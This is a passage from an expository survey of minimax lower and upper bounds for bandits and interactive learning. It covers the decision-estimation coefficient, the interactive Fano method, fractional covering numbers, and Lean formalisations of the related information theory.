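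The 100-arm example shows why mixtures matter. If the reference is the instance in which arm 7 is good, a learner that always plays arm 7 has no regret on it. Every other instance has H²_w = 2 and violates the constraint, so the coefficient is zero. If the reference is instead the average of all 100 instances, every profile gives some arm i a share of at most 1%. The instance in which arm i is good has H²_w below 0.03, and the learner's regret there is at least 0.99 per round. With K arms, the same calculation gives a coefficient close to 1 whenever ε² is at least 3/K. At a radius of order 1/√T, regret therefore grows linearly until T is of order K, which is correct up to a constant.

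The constrained DEC resembles a classical quantity in statistics, the modulus of continuity. Suppose we want to estimate some number θ(P), such as a mean, from T independent observations with distribution P. The modulus is

ω(ε) = max { |θ(P) − θ(Q)| : H(P, Q) ≤ ε }.

Le Cam's two-point method shows that the worst-case error is at least of order ω(c/√T) for a small constant c. For the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, ω(ε) is about 2ε for small ε, which gives the rate 1/√T. David Donoho and Richard Liu developed this theory in papers from 1987 and 1991. The DEC also sets a limit on Hellinger distance, but the learner's profile determines both the distance and the loss.

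### Rates for standard classes

This notation gives a short proof of the √(KT) bound. Let all K arms be fair coins in the reference ν, and let alternative i raise the bias of arm i to ½ + Δ. For small Δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the two coins is about Δ². Any profile gives some arm i a share of at most 1/K, so H²_w(ν, ν′) is at most about Δ²/K. Setting Δ = ε√K satisfies the constraint and makes the regret per round on alternative i at least (1 − 1/K) · ε√K. With a radius ε of order 1/√T, the total regret over T rounds is of order √(KT).

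Foster and Rakhlin turn this argument into a general recipe. Suppose ℳ contains N instances, each differing from the reference at a different single decision. Suppose also that, in each instance, the squared Hellinger distance at that decision is at most β² and every other decision loses at least α per round. Then decᶜ(ε; ν) is at least of order α once ε reaches β/√N.

For example, suppose the arms are points in a d-dimensional cube and the mean reward differs between two points by at most their distance. About N = h^{−d} separate bumps of height h fit in the cube, and each alternative adds one bump to a flat reference. Setting h/√N = h^{1+d/2} equal to ε gives h = ε^{2/(d+2)}. The learner can detect each bump from a whole region of arms instead of a single arm, but the calculation is the same.

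The table gives the orders of magnitude for several classes, without constants.

| Class | Constrained DEC, at least | Lower bound on regret | Best possible rate, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-armed bandit | ε√K | √(KT) | The same |
| K arms, all rewards visible | ε | √T | The same |
| One good arm that a single pull identifies | constant for ε ≥ 1/√K | min(K, T) | The same |
| Linear bandit in d dimensions | ε√d | √(dT) | d√T |
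| Arms in a d-dimensional cube, smooth rewards | ε^{2/(d+2)} | T^{(d+1)/(d+2)} | The same |
| Episodic decision process, total reward at most 1 | ε√(HSA) | √(HSAT) | The same, for large T |

The last row agrees with the earlier bound of √(H³SAT) for transitions that change by stage. Rewards in that bound can be as large as 1 at each of H stages, and scaling the total reward to at most 1 divides regret by H.

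The DEC can also show that a problem is impractical to learn. One example is reinforcement learning with very many states, under the assumption that the value of the best policy is a linear function of d known features of the state and action. Other researchers had proved that this assumption is too weak to make learning practical, and Foster and colleagues recovered the result from the DEC. For large d and H, regret grows linearly until the number of episodes is exponential in the smaller of d and H.

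### A first lower bound

The DEC concerns r_ν′(w), the regret on ν′ of w, where w is the algorithm's profile on ν. A lower bound requires r_ν′(w′), where w′ is the algorithm's profile on ν′. The remaining step is to relate the two regrets by a change of measure.

Foster and Rakhlin begin with a simple version. Let D be the largest value of decᶜ(ε; ν) over all references, including those that are not mixtures of ℳ. If

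Tε² ≤ D/56,

then every algorithm has regret of at least D/6 per round on some instance in ℳ.

For the proof, run the algorithm on the reference that attains D. Its profile w there has an alternative ν′ in ℳ with r_ν′(w) ≥ D and H²_w(ν, ν′) ≤ ε². The squared Hellinger distance between the two histories is at most 7Tε², and so at most D/8. By data processing, the same limit applies to the distance between the profiles w and w′. A loss between 0 and 1 satisfies the multiplicative inequality

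r_ν′(w) ≤ 3 r_ν′(w′) + 4 H²(w, w′).

The left-hand side is at least D and the last term is at most D/2, so r_ν′(w′) is at least D/6.

The side condition greatly weakens the bound. In the K-armed bandit, D is about ε√K, so ε can be at most about √K/(56T). The resulting bound on total regret is about K/336, which does not grow with T. The condition is needed because the proof uses only the average loss D, which might come entirely from decisions that lose 1 and have a total share of D. To rule out that the algorithm avoids those decisions on ν′, the proof needs the distance between the two histories to be smaller than D, and a small constant distance is not enough. With this condition, the proof works for any loss between 0 and 1, even if the learner never sees its rewards.

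### The main theorem

The September 2026 edition of Foster and Rakhlin's monograph removes the side condition for regret. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every algorithm satisfies

max over ν′ in ℳ of R_T(ν′)/T ≥ ⅛ · ( decᶜ(ε) − 6ε − 1/T ), with ε = 1/(24√T).

The proof stops the algorithm once it has accumulated enough regret on the reference, then compares the two instances on the same event. Let R be the left-hand side, the algorithm's largest regret per round on ℳ. Choose a threshold s just above 4R + 2ε. If s is 1 or more, the theorem holds trivially because the DEC never exceeds 1.

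1. Run the algorithm on the reference ν and keep a running total of its regret. Let τ be the first round in which the total reaches sT, or T if it never does. After τ, replace the algorithm's choices with the best decision for ν. Let w be the average profile of this modified run. One round adds at most 1 to the total, so r_ν(w) is less than s + 1/T.
2. Suppose that some ν′ with H²_w(ν, ν′) ≤ ε² has r_ν′(w) > 2s + √2·ε + 1/T. It cannot be ν itself, so it belongs to ℳ. Since the learner observes rewards between 0 and 1, instances that produce similar data have similar mean rewards. Averaged over w, the means under ν and ν′ differ by at most √2·ε. The profile therefore earns nearly the same on both instances but falls much further short of the best on ν′. It follows that the best decision on ν′ earns more than the best decision on ν by over s.
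3. Take any history up to round τ and work out the regret of its decisions on ν′. Let X be the sum of the differences in mean reward between ν and ν′ over those decisions. Each round's regret on ν′ is at least s plus its regret on ν, apart from the difference counted in X. If τ = T, the s terms alone sum to sT. If the total on ν reached the threshold, the regret on ν is at least sT. In both cases the regret on ν′ is at least sT − X.
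4. On ν, the average of X² is at most 2ε²T², so X is at most 2εT with probability at least ½. The histories up to τ have squared Hellinger distance at most 7Tε² = 7/576, so their total variation distance is less than ¼. On ν′, X is therefore at most 2εT with probability at least ¼. Regret cannot fall after τ, so the expected regret on ν′ is at least ¼(s − 2ε)T. By the choice of s this exceeds RT, which contradicts the definition of R.
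5. No such ν′ exists, so every instance within the radius has r_ν′(w) ≤ 2s + √2·ε + 1/T. The DEC takes the minimum over all profiles and w is one of them, so decᶜ(ε; ν) obeys the same limit. Letting s fall to 4R + 2ε makes the limit at most 8R + 6ε + 1/T, and rearranging gives the theorem.

The reference may be a mixture outside ℳ, where the algorithm could have any amount of regret. Stopping limits this regret, and the threshold then guarantees high regret on ν′ in every history with small X. The proof only needs these histories to have constant probability, so it is now enough for the two instances to be within a constant distance of each other. The proof uses bounded rewards only to link the data to the mean rewards, and normal rewards with variance 1 and means between 0 and 1 satisfy a similar link with different constants.

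The theorem's constants are poor. With 100 Bernoulli arms and 10,000 rounds, the family of raised arms gives decᶜ(ε) ≥ 0.0041, and the theorem then gives a lower bound on regret of about 1.9. Auer and colleagues' theorem gives a lower bound of 50. With 40 arms or fewer and the same number of rounds, the decᶜ calculation gives no positive bound.

Foster and colleagues had proved the first version in 2023 with a longer argument. They first proved the bound for references inside ℳ. They then showed that an algorithm with regret R on every instance in ℳ can be turned into one with regret of order R log T on ℳ and one additional instance. Applying the bound to this enlarged class allows references outside ℳ, but loses a factor of log T.

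Their paper also covers learners that explore freely for T rounds and are judged only on a final decision. The coefficient then has two profiles, one for exploring, which determines the information, and one for the final decision, which determines the loss. The proof uses two instances close to the reference. The first is ν¹, and the second, ν², is chosen so that the final decisions that are good for ν¹ do badly on it. Since both instances are close to the reference, they are close to each other, so the algorithm's final decision has a similar distribution on both and must fail on one of them. The reference serves only as a midpoint and need not belong to ℳ. For K arms, this gives a lower bound of order √(K/T) on the final error.

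### A penalty instead of a limit

The original DEC of 2021 subtracts the information from the regret instead of limiting it. For a price γ > 0, this penalised or "offset" form is

decᵒ(γ; ν) = min over w of max over ν′ in ℳ of [ r_ν′(w) − γ · H²_w(ν, ν′) ].

For the K coins, an alternative with gap Δ gives about Δ − γΔ²/K, and the best choice of Δ makes this of order K/γ. In simplified form and up to logarithms, the 2021 lower bound on regret is

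max over γ of min { T · decᵒ(γ), γ }.

With decᵒ(γ) = K/γ, the two terms are equal at γ = √(KT), so the bound is again √(KT).

The 2021 theorem required the reference to belong to ℳ and the alternatives to be local, meaning that their best mean reward could exceed the reference's by at most an amount of order γ/T. Without the locality requirement, the opponent could accept the penalty and pick an alternative with regret high enough to outweigh it, even though the learner would soon detect that alternative. The theorem's bound on regret also held only with some small probability. A second version covered expected regret, but it required the gap of every decision to be nearly the same on both instances. The constrained form needs none of these restrictions, because its limit on Hellinger distance already excludes alternatives that the learner could detect.

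The two forms look like the two sides of a standard duality in optimisation, but only one direction holds in general:

decᶜ(ε; ν) ≤ min over γ of { max(decᵒ(γ; ν), 0) + γε² }.

Foster and Rakhlin give an example, adapted from the 2023 paper, in which the two sides differ greatly. The learner can choose one of T² arms or an extra revealing decision. In instance i, arm i always pays 1 and the other arms always pay ½. The revealing decision pays 0 and reveals i with probability 1/√T. In one further instance, all arms pay ½, and the revealing decision reveals the index of a random arm with the same probability.

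With T² arms, a learner will almost certainly not find the good arm by trial and error in T rounds. Repeating the revealing decision until it reveals the good arm takes about √T rounds, so regret of order √T is possible. The constrained DEC gives the same rate. If the learner picks the revealing decision with probability x, it gains information of order x/√T per round. This information must exceed a limit of order 1/T to exclude the wrong arms, so x needs to be only of order 1/√T. The loss per round is then also of order 1/√T, which adds up to order √T over T rounds.

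Under the penalised form, the learner must make the penalty outweigh a loss of at least ¼ per round. The penalty is at most about 2γx/√T, so x has to be about √T/(8γ), and on the instance without a good arm this costs x/2 per round. The coefficient is therefore of order √T/γ for γ above √T. The corresponding guarantee on regret has a second term of order γ, and the sum

T · √T/γ + γ

is smallest at γ = T^{3/4}, where it is of order T^{3/4}. For a million rounds, T^{3/4} is about 32,000 and √T is 1,000.

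The constrained and penalised forms of the decision-estimation coefficient give the same rates for most classes that researchers study. The constrained form is better suited to lower bounds, while the penalised form is usually easier to calculate and leads directly to an algorithm.

### The matching algorithm and the cost of estimation

Foster and colleagues call this algorithm Estimation-to-Decisions. In round t it uses the data so far to form an estimate ν̂_t of the true instance. It then draws its decision from the profile w_t that attains the minimum in decᵒ(γ; ν̂_t).

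The analysis is short. Let ν now be the true instance. The expected regret in round t is

[ r_ν(w_t) − γ · H²_{w_t}(ν̂_t, ν) ] + γ · H²_{w_t}(ν̂_t, ν).

The bracket is at most decᵒ(γ; ν̂_t), because w_t guards against every instance in ℳ and ν is one of them. Summing over the rounds gives

R_T(ν) ≤ T · decᵒ(γ) + γ · Est,

where decᵒ(γ) is the largest coefficient over the estimates that can occur, and Est is the expected total estimation error in squared Hellinger distance. In each round the learner therefore either has low regret or makes an observation that its estimate predicted badly, and the second cannot happen too often.

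For a finite class of |ℳ| instances, the learner can keep Est to at most log|ℳ| by using as its estimate an average of all the instances, weighted by the probability each gives the data so far. Together, these estimates assign the complete record at least 1/|ℳ| times its probability under the true instance, so the log-likelihood ratio never exceeds log|ℳ|. By the chain rule, the expectation of this ratio is the total KL divergence between the true instance and the estimates, which is at least the total squared Hellinger distance. Mixtures of members of ℳ first entered the upper bounds through these estimates, and the 2023 lower bound showed that they belong in the lower bounds too.

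A more elaborate version of the algorithm, from the 2023 paper, uses the constrained form. If the coefficient does not shrink too quickly with ε, its regret is at most of order

T log T · decᶜ(ε̄) + √(T log|ℳ|), with ε̄ of order √(log|ℳ|/T).

The lower bound has the same coefficient at a radius of order 1/√T. Apart from the factor log T and the lower-order terms, the two bounds differ only in the radius, which is larger by a factor of √(log|ℳ|) in the upper bound because of the error in estimating the instance.

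The log|ℳ| term can make the guarantee much weaker. Suppose there are 100 arms and each mean can take 100 values. Then log|ℳ| is 100 log 100 ≈ 461, and the guarantee exceeds √(KT) by a factor of about 21. But a learner does not need to know the means of all the bad arms. Foster and colleagues also prove that some algorithm has a guarantee that depends on the number of decisions instead of the number of instances, if the coefficient is computed for the class enlarged to include all mixtures of its members. For the K-armed bandit this gives √(KT log K), which reduces the factor from 21 to about 2 in this example.

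The true rate sometimes matches the lower bound from the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) and sometimes the upper bound. For K arms, the lower bound √(KT) is correct, and the extra √(log K) factor in the upper bound is unnecessary. For linear bandits on the unit ball, the logarithm of the number of decisions that matter is about d, so the upper bound is d√T up to logarithms. This is the correct rate, and the lower bound √(dT) is too small by a factor of √d. The DEC has the same form in both cases, ε√K and ε√d, so no formula that contains only the DEC can give both rates. Later work, including that of Chen and colleagues, adds a second quantity to account for estimation.

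The gap matters less for the question of whether a class can be learned at all. Foster and colleagues assume that the logarithm of the number of decisions grows more slowly than T^a for some a < 1, and that ℳ contains all its mixtures. If decᵒ(γ) falls at least as fast as some power of 1/γ, then under mild technical conditions some algorithm has worst-case regret below T^b for some b < 1. If decᵒ(γ) falls more slowly than every such power, any algorithm's worst-case regret grows faster than T^b for every b < 1.

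## Joining the method to minimax statistics, 2024 to 2026

For d-dimensional linear bandits, the DEC lower bound on regret is too small by a factor of √d. Fano's and Assouad's methods recover this factor by comparing many instances. But the classical Fano method assumes that no decision suits two instances, and it requires an upper bound on how much information the data give about the instance, which is hard to derive when the learner chooses its own data. In 2024 Chen and colleagues proved a theorem that avoids both problems. They call it the interactive Fano method, and it includes the classical methods and the DEC bound as special cases.

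### The interactive Fano method

Fix an algorithm. Let P_ν be the distribution of its history on instance ν, including any final answer, and let ℓ(ν, h) be the loss on ν when the history is h. The loss can be the regret or the error of the final answer. The theorem has four ingredients:

- a prior, which is a probability distribution over instances;
- a reference distribution Q for the history, which can be any distribution;
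- a divergence D;
- the probability g that the loss is below a chosen level ε when the instance comes from the prior and the history comes from Q, independently of the instance.

Chen and colleagues call a history drawn from Q "ghost data". Such a history contains no information about the instance, so g measures how often it has low loss by luck.

D can be any f-divergence, meaning D(P, Q) = E_Q[f(p/q)] for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Taking f(x) = x log x gives KL divergence, f(x) = (√x − 1)² gives squared Hellinger distance, and f(x) = ½|x − 1| gives total variation.

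Let s be the probability of a loss below ε with real data, where the history comes from P_ν. Write D(s, g) for the divergence between two coins with biases s and g. Then

D(s, g) ≤ average over the prior of D(P_ν, Q).

If the right-hand side is small, low loss cannot be much more likely with real data than by luck. If that side is below D(1−δ, g) for some δ with g ≤ 1 − δ, the loss is at least ε with probability at least δ. The expected loss averaged over the prior is then at least δε, so the expected loss is at least δε on some instance.

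The proof compares two experiments that each produce an instance ν and a history h. In both, ν comes from the prior. In the real experiment, h comes from P_ν, and in the ghost experiment, it comes from Q. The prior cancels in the likelihood ratio, so the divergence between the experiments equals the average of D(P_ν, Q) over the prior. The event ℓ(ν, h) < ε has probability s in the real experiment and g in the ghost experiment. Applying the data processing inequality to the indicator of this event gives the theorem. The statement about δ follows because D(s, g) grows as s rises above g.

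When D is KL divergence, Balsubramani's chain-rule identity also gives the exact loss in this data-processing step.

The theorem handles the bandit problem in which the classical Fano method gave too small a bound. Suppose one of 100 arms has mean 0.1 and the others have mean 0, with normal rewards of variance 1, and the learner must name the good arm with probability 90%. The classical method counts each pull as contributing the largest possible divergence, 0.005. The total must reach kl(0.9, 0.01) = 3.82, so the lower bound is only 764 pulls.

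For the interactive method, let the prior be uniform and let Q be the history when all arms have mean 0. For D, take KL divergence with its arguments exchanged, which is the f-divergence with f(x) = −log x. The divergence decomposition gives

KL(Q, P_i) = 0.005 · E_Q[N_i(T)].

The expected pulls sum to T, so the average over the 100 instances is 0.00005 T. The ghost answer is right with probability 0.01, so this average must be at least kl(0.01, 0.9) = 2.22, and the learner needs at least about 44,500 pulls. Like the √(KT) proof, this argument avoids the circularity of the classical method by counting pulls under a reference with no arm to find.

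The theorem also applies when instances share good decisions. If 60 of 100 arms are optimal, the classical separation condition fails. But g is only 0.6 for a randomly labelled instance, so a learner with little information still picks a bad arm nearly 40% of the time.

### How the older methods follow

Each older method is a particular choice of the four ingredients.

| Method | Prior | Reference Q | Divergence | Ghost probability g |
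|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fano | Uniform over N separated instances | Average of their histories | KL | At most 1/N |
| Le Cam | One half on each of two instances or mixtures | Average of the two histories | Total variation | At most ½ |
| Assouad | As for Le Cam, once per coordinate | As for Le Cam | Total variation | At most ½ per coordinate |
| DEC | A single instance chosen to suit the algorithm | History on the reference model | Squared Hellinger | Depends on the algorithm |

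In Fano's method, the average divergence is the mutual information between the instance and the history. The method needs separation only to show that g is at most 1/N. Without separation, we can bound g by the largest total prior probability of the instances on which any single answer has low loss. If 1,000 instances are equally likely and no answer has low loss on more than five of them, g is at most 1/200.

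In Le Cam's method, the average of P and P′ is at total variation distance ½TV(P, P′) from each, so the theorem gives s ≤ ½ + ½TV(P, P′), and the expected loss is at least (ε/2)(1 − TV(P, P′)). Le Cam's convex-hull method replaces the two instances with mixtures over two groups of instances, where no answer has loss below ε on both an instance from the first group and an instance from the second.

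Testing against a mixture of alternatives can be much harder than testing against any one of them. Suppose a statistician has one normal reading of variance 1 from each of 10,000 sensors and must decide whether all the means are 0 or one sensor has mean 2. If the statistician knows which sensor to check, the best test has error probabilities that sum to 0.32. If the sensor is unknown and equally likely to be any of them, the sum is at least 0.96 for every test. Comparing the all-zero instance with a single alternative cannot give a lower bound above 0.32.

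Assouad's lemma follows from applying the convex-hull method to each coordinate of the cube and adding the resulting bounds. For each coordinate, one group contains the corners with a plus sign in that coordinate, and the other contains those with a minus sign. The total variation distance between the two groups' mixtures is at most the average distance between neighbouring corners.

The classical Fano method cannot yield Le Cam's bound because it always measures information by KL divergence. Suppose that, with probability ½, an experiment reveals which of two equally likely instances is true, and otherwise it reveals nothing. The total variation distance is ½, and Le Cam's method gives a lower bound of 25% on the average error. This bound is exact, since the learner must guess half the time. The mutual information is ½ log 2, from which even the sharper two-instance form of Fano's inequality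 gives a lower bound of only 11%.

The DEC bound puts the whole prior on one alternative ν′ and takes Q to be the history on a reference ν. Let p be the probability, on ν, that the algorithm's final decision would lose at least ε on ν′, and let w be the profile of its exploration on ν. By the theorem and the bound on squared Hellinger distance over T rounds, the decision loses at least ε on ν′ itself with probability at least

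( √p − √(7T · H²_w(ν, ν′)) )²,

provided the bracket is positive. If p is 0.5 and 7T · H²_w is 0.04, this is 26%. The argument does not require the decision to be good on ν, so it needs no separation between the two instances.

This leads to the quantile DEC, which uses a quantile of the loss in place of its mean. Its lower bound holds for any loss, including losses for which the 2023 bounds were loose. For rewards, it recovers the constrained DEC bound on the final decision, up to constants. A similar argument for regret improves the 2023 bound by a factor of log T.

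### The missing estimation term

For a linear bandit on the unit ball with d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the correct rate of d²/ε² gives 1,000,000 rounds, ignoring constants, while the DEC's d/ε² gives 10,000. The extra factor of d comes from estimating a direction in d dimensions.

Suppose θ is drawn from a normal prior with variance r²/(4d) in each coordinate, discarding draws longer than r. An action chosen without knowledge of θ has a typical mean reward of size r/(2√d), so one round has a divergence of about r²/(8d) from a bandit with no signal. A two-point comparison must keep the total divergence over T rounds below a constant, which limits r to order √(d/T). Fano's method allows the information to grow in proportion to log(1/g), where g is the probability that a fixed action points close to θ. Since g is exponentially small in d, log(1/g) is of order d, and r can be of order d/√T, which is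 larger by a factor of √d.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loss in problems without actions. For M hypotheses, a bound from Pinsker's inequality is generally weaker by a factor of log M than one from Fano's, and log M is of order d when the hypotheses are separated directions in d dimensions.

The learner can aim its actions at θ as it learns, so the information per round may rise well above r²/(8d). If we allowed every round its largest possible divergence, we would be back at r of order √(d/T). Chen and colleagues instead follow the total information, using a calculation by Rajaraman and co-authors from 2023. With a normal prior, round t adds ½ log(1 + v_t) on average, where v_t is the remaining variance of the chosen action's mean reward. Repeating an action reduces this variance, so aiming at θ soon reveals little more. The sum is largest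 when the actions cover all directions evenly, and with the draws limited to length r it is at most

d · log( 1 + r²T/(4d²) ).

For d = 100 and r = d/(2√T), this is at most 6.1. If success means that the final action is within a squared distance of ½ from the direction of θ, log(1/g) is about 37, so the algorithm succeeds with probability at most about 18%. An action farther away than this typically loses a constant fraction of r, so reducing the error to ε takes order d²/ε² rounds.

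### The fractional covering number

The calculation for linear bandits depends on a prior designed for them. For a bound that applies to any class, Chen and colleagues define the fractional covering number

N(ε) = min over w of max over ν in ℳ of 1 / w(decisions that lose at most ε on ν),

where w is a distribution over decisions. If we draw decisions blindly from the best w, N(ε) is the average number of draws needed to hit a near-optimal decision on the worst instance.

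In a bandit where any one of K arms may be the only good one, the best w is uniform and N is K. If any 10 of 100 arms may be the good ones, N is 10. A fixed list guaranteed to contain a good arm would need 91 arms, because a list of 90 could miss all 10 good ones. Random draws avoid this problem, so a fractional cover can be much smaller than an ordinary one.

When the loss is a distance between the chosen decision and the best one, N(ε) lies between the ordinary covering numbers at scales 2ε and ε. The same quantity therefore appears in many classical estimation bounds.

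For the lower bound, run the algorithm on a fixed reference and let w be the distribution of its final decision. By definition, some instance makes this decision near-optimal with probability at most about 1/N(ε), which limits g. Suppose also that, for every instance and decision, the KL divergence of one observation from the reference is at most C. The divergence between the histories is then at most CT. To have loss at most ε with probability at least one half on every instance, the learner needs

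T ≥ ( log N(ε) − 2 ) / (2C).

For normal rewards with variance 1 and means between 0 and 1, C is ½ and the bound is log N(ε) − 2.

For an upper bound, the learner draws N(ε) · log(1/δ) decisions from the best w. With probability at least 1 − δ, one of them is near-optimal. With 10 good arms out of 100 and δ = 0.01, this takes 46 draws. The learner then runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on only the drawn decisions. Its regret is at most εT plus a term of order √(N(ε)T), up to logarithms. Bringing the regret per round down to ε therefore takes at most order N(ε/2)/ε² rounds.

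### Which bandits can be learned

A class is learnable if, for every ε > 0, some algorithm brings the worst-case regret per round below ε in a finite number of rounds. For normal rewards with variance 1 and means between 0 and 1, the two bounds imply that a class is learnable exactly when N(ε) is finite for every ε > 0.

For example, suppose one of infinitely many arms has mean 1 and the rest have mean 0. Any w gives some arms an arbitrarily small share, so N is infinite for ε below 1 and the class is not learnable. Now suppose instead that the arms are the points between 0 and 1, and that the mean rewards of any two arms differ by at most the distance between them. Every point within ε of the best arm is then near-optimal, so the uniform w gives N(ε) ≤ 1/ε and the class is learnable.

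Hanneke and Yang showed in 2023 that, for some classes of noiseless bandits, the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute learnability. Their argument relies on noiseless rewards, so it does not conflict with the theorem of Chen and colleagues. They had already shown that 1/N determines how hard learning is for noiseless bandits whose rewards are only 0 or 1.

The theorem determines whether learning is possible, but its upper and lower bounds on how long learning takes differ exponentially. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, except where log K is itself the bound.

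| Class | Lower bound, log N | Rounds needed for regret ε per round | Upper bound, N/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| K arms | log K | K/ε² | K/ε² |
| Linear bandit in d dimensions | d | d²/ε² | exponential in d |

For 1,000 arms and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is about 7 rounds and the upper bound is about 100,000. The upper bound has the right order for K-armed bandits, but linear bandits need a number of rounds much closer to the lower bound. No formula that contains only N and ε can therefore give the right order for both.

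### What closes for convex classes

Combining N with the DEC gives much closer bounds. Let n(ε) be the number of rounds needed to bring worst-case regret per round down to ε. Let n_DEC(ε) be the corresponding figure from the DEC, which is the smallest 1/η² with decᶜ(η) ≤ ε. Foster and colleagues had shown that n(ε) lies between n_DEC(ε) and n_DEC(ε) · log|ℳ|, up to logarithmic factors. For a convex class, meaning one that contains all mixtures of its members, Chen and colleagues prove

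max{ n_DEC(ε), log N(2ε)/C } ≲ n(ε) ≲ n_DEC(ε) · log N(ε/2),

where ≲ hides constants and logarithmic factors. For bandits, it is enough that the set of possible mean-reward functions is convex, as it is for K-armed, linear and concave bandits.

The upper bound comes from an existing algorithm, Exploration-by-Optimization, with new initial weights. The algorithm keeps weights on the decisions and updates them after each observation. If the initial weights are the w that attains N(ε), the near-optimal decisions start with a total weight of at least 1/N(ε), and learning which they are adds only a multiple of log N(ε) to the regret. For an algorithm that estimates the whole instance, log|ℳ| replaces log N(ε). For concave bandits in d dimensions, log|ℳ| is exponential in d after the instances are suitably rounded, while log N(ε) grows roughly linearly in d.

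The lower bound is the larger of two quantities and the upper bound is their product, so if C is a constant, the upper bound is at most about the square of the lower bound. Chen and colleagues describe this as closing the gap "up to polynomial factors". The bounds for two familiar classes with ε = 0.1 are as follows, again without constants.

| Class | n_DEC | log N | Lower bound | Upper bound | Correct order |
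|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 arms | 10,000 | 4.6 | 10,000 | 46,000 | 10,000 |
| Linear bandit, d = 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The general theorem is therefore not enough to distinguish d/ε² from d²/ε², which still requires the separate information calculation for linear bandits. The comparison also leaves out the difference between N(2ε) and N(ε/2) and assumes that the DEC does not shrink much faster than its radius. Without this assumption, the upper bound grows by a factor of about 1/ε.

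If the class is not convex, the upper bound uses the DEC of the class enlarged to include all its mixtures, and this larger class may be much harder to learn. The enlargement is sometimes unavoidable. In 2023, Chen and co-authors constructed decision processes with hidden states for which no polynomial in the n_DEC of the original class and the logarithm of the number of decisions bounds the number of rounds needed.

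### Following the learner's state

In *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026), Yunbei Xu, a co-author of the interactive Fano paper, follows a run round by round, whereas the DEC summarises the whole run by a single coefficient. The paper describes the learner's situation by a state that retains enough of the history to determine the available actions, the next observation's distribution, the loss and the next state. The full history always qualifies, but a shorter summary may be enough.

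The analyst also chooses an index Y, the feature of the instance that the learner needs to know. In a bandit, Y can be the best arm instead of all the means. With 100 arms, identifying the best one takes at most log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats of information, usually far less than identifying all the means.

For the upper bound, the algorithm keeps a belief q_t over the values of Y. In each round, subtract from the loss a price γ times the expected increase in log q_t(y*), where y* is the true value. The increases telescope, so their sum is at most log(1/q₁(y*)). The regret is therefore at most

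W + γ log(1/q₁(y*)),

where W is the value of a game in which the learner minimises the total of loss minus priced information and an opponent picks a possible instance in every round. Xu proves this for an index with finitely or countably many values. The belief in y* must stay positive, and the opponent's choices must always include the true instance. For K normal arms with variance 1 and means between −1 and 1, the bound is 2√(KT log K), or about 960 for 10 arms and 10,000 rounds.

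The lower bound adapts the interactive Fano method, with KL divergence and the average history under a prior as Q. Let I be the mutual information between Y and the history, and let g be the probability that a ghost history has regret of at most r per round. If

I + log 2 ≤ ½ log(1/g),

the expected regret is at least Tr/2. To cover all algorithms, Xu bounds the largest possible I and the largest possible g by two further round-by-round recursions. This requires a state that also determines the posterior distribution of Y and the predicted observations and losses for each value of Y. The cumulative loss must also be non-negative. The recursions keep track of how earlier observations change what later ones can reveal, but someone still has to solve or bound them for each problem.

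The upper and lower bounds match only under extra conditions. The upper bound must be of order Tr when log(1/g) is substituted for log(1/q₁(y*)), and it must not grow too much when the real value of log(1/q₁(y*)) is put back. It is not enough for the two logarithms to agree. Xu gives normal K-armed bandits and linear bandits on the cube as examples where the bounds match. On the cube, Y is the list of d signs, so log(1/q₁(y*)) is d log 2 for a uniform initial belief. The probability of getting most of the signs right from a ghost history is exponentially small in d, so log(1/g) is also of order d.

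Xu's main application is to kernel bandits, in which a kernel function specifies how closely the rewards of different actions are related. GP-UCB, a standard algorithm for these problems, plays the action with the highest predicted reward plus a multiple of the prediction's standard deviation. For every α between 0 and ¼, Xu constructs a kernel for which the minimax regret is of order T^{1−α} at infinitely many horizons T. At those horizons, two versions of GP-UCB have regret of order T on one fixed instance. Ignoring constants, for α = 0.2 and T = 1,000,000, the minimax regret would be about 63,000 and the regret of GP-UCB about 1,000,000.

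GP-UCB fails there because many low-value actions increase the multiple of the standard deviation, and the algorithm keeps exploring those actions. A policy that considers only a suitable finite set of actions and uses the best action as its index attains the minimax rate. The linear lower bound applies only to the two specified versions of GP-UCB.

### Extensions to rare large losses

Several other recent papers extend the interactive Fano method to different measures of loss, without closing the estimation gap. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) finds one threshold that holds for all algorithms, so a single calculation gives a lower bound on the loss exceeded with probability δ, for every δ below the threshold. The theorem of Chen and colleagues applies to one algorithm at a time and typically needs a new choice of Q for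 each δ. *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (2026) develops quantile bounds for learners that must also protect privacy.

*Generalizing the Fano inequality further* (2026) bounds the risk in the upper tail of the loss for a fixed prior. *Lower bounds for Bayesian CVaR in interactive problems with local differential privacy* (2026) studies one measure of this risk, CVaR, which is the average loss over a stated worst fraction of outcomes.

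### Computer-checked proofs

A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. No computer-checked proof of the interactive Fano theorem appears to exist yet, although most of its ingredients have been checked. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) draws on a Lean project by Degenne and Lorenzo Luccioli that covers data processing for f-divergences and the chain rule for KL divergence. At that time, Lean's main library, Mathlib, contained the definition of KL divergence but only a few of its properties.

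*Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026) defines mutual information in Lean as the KL divergence between a joint distribution and the product of its marginals. This is the divergence between the real and ghost experiments when Q is the average history.

Mathlib can also describe adaptive data naturally, using Markov kernels, which assign a probability distribution to each input. A bandit algorithm is a sequence of kernels from past histories to the next arm, and an instance is a kernel from arms to rewards. The composition-product combines two kernels into the joint distribution of their outputs, and repeating it builds up a history. Regrouping the rounds takes no effort on paper but needs extra steps in Lean, because ((x, y), z) and (x, (y, z)) have different types.

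Complete Lean proofs of lower bounds already exist for problems in which the learner does not choose the data. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) includes one for multiclass classification, which constructs a hard instance for each learner. The code, which also covers the main parts of the upper bound, is about 4,500 lines long.

*Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) gives a Lean proof of the local asymptotic minimax bound, a classical limit on the accuracy of estimators in large samples. The textbook states the theorem for any sequence of estimators, but its proof begins by adding two assumptions, one about the estimators and one about the loss function. The Lean version includes both assumptions in the theorem statement.
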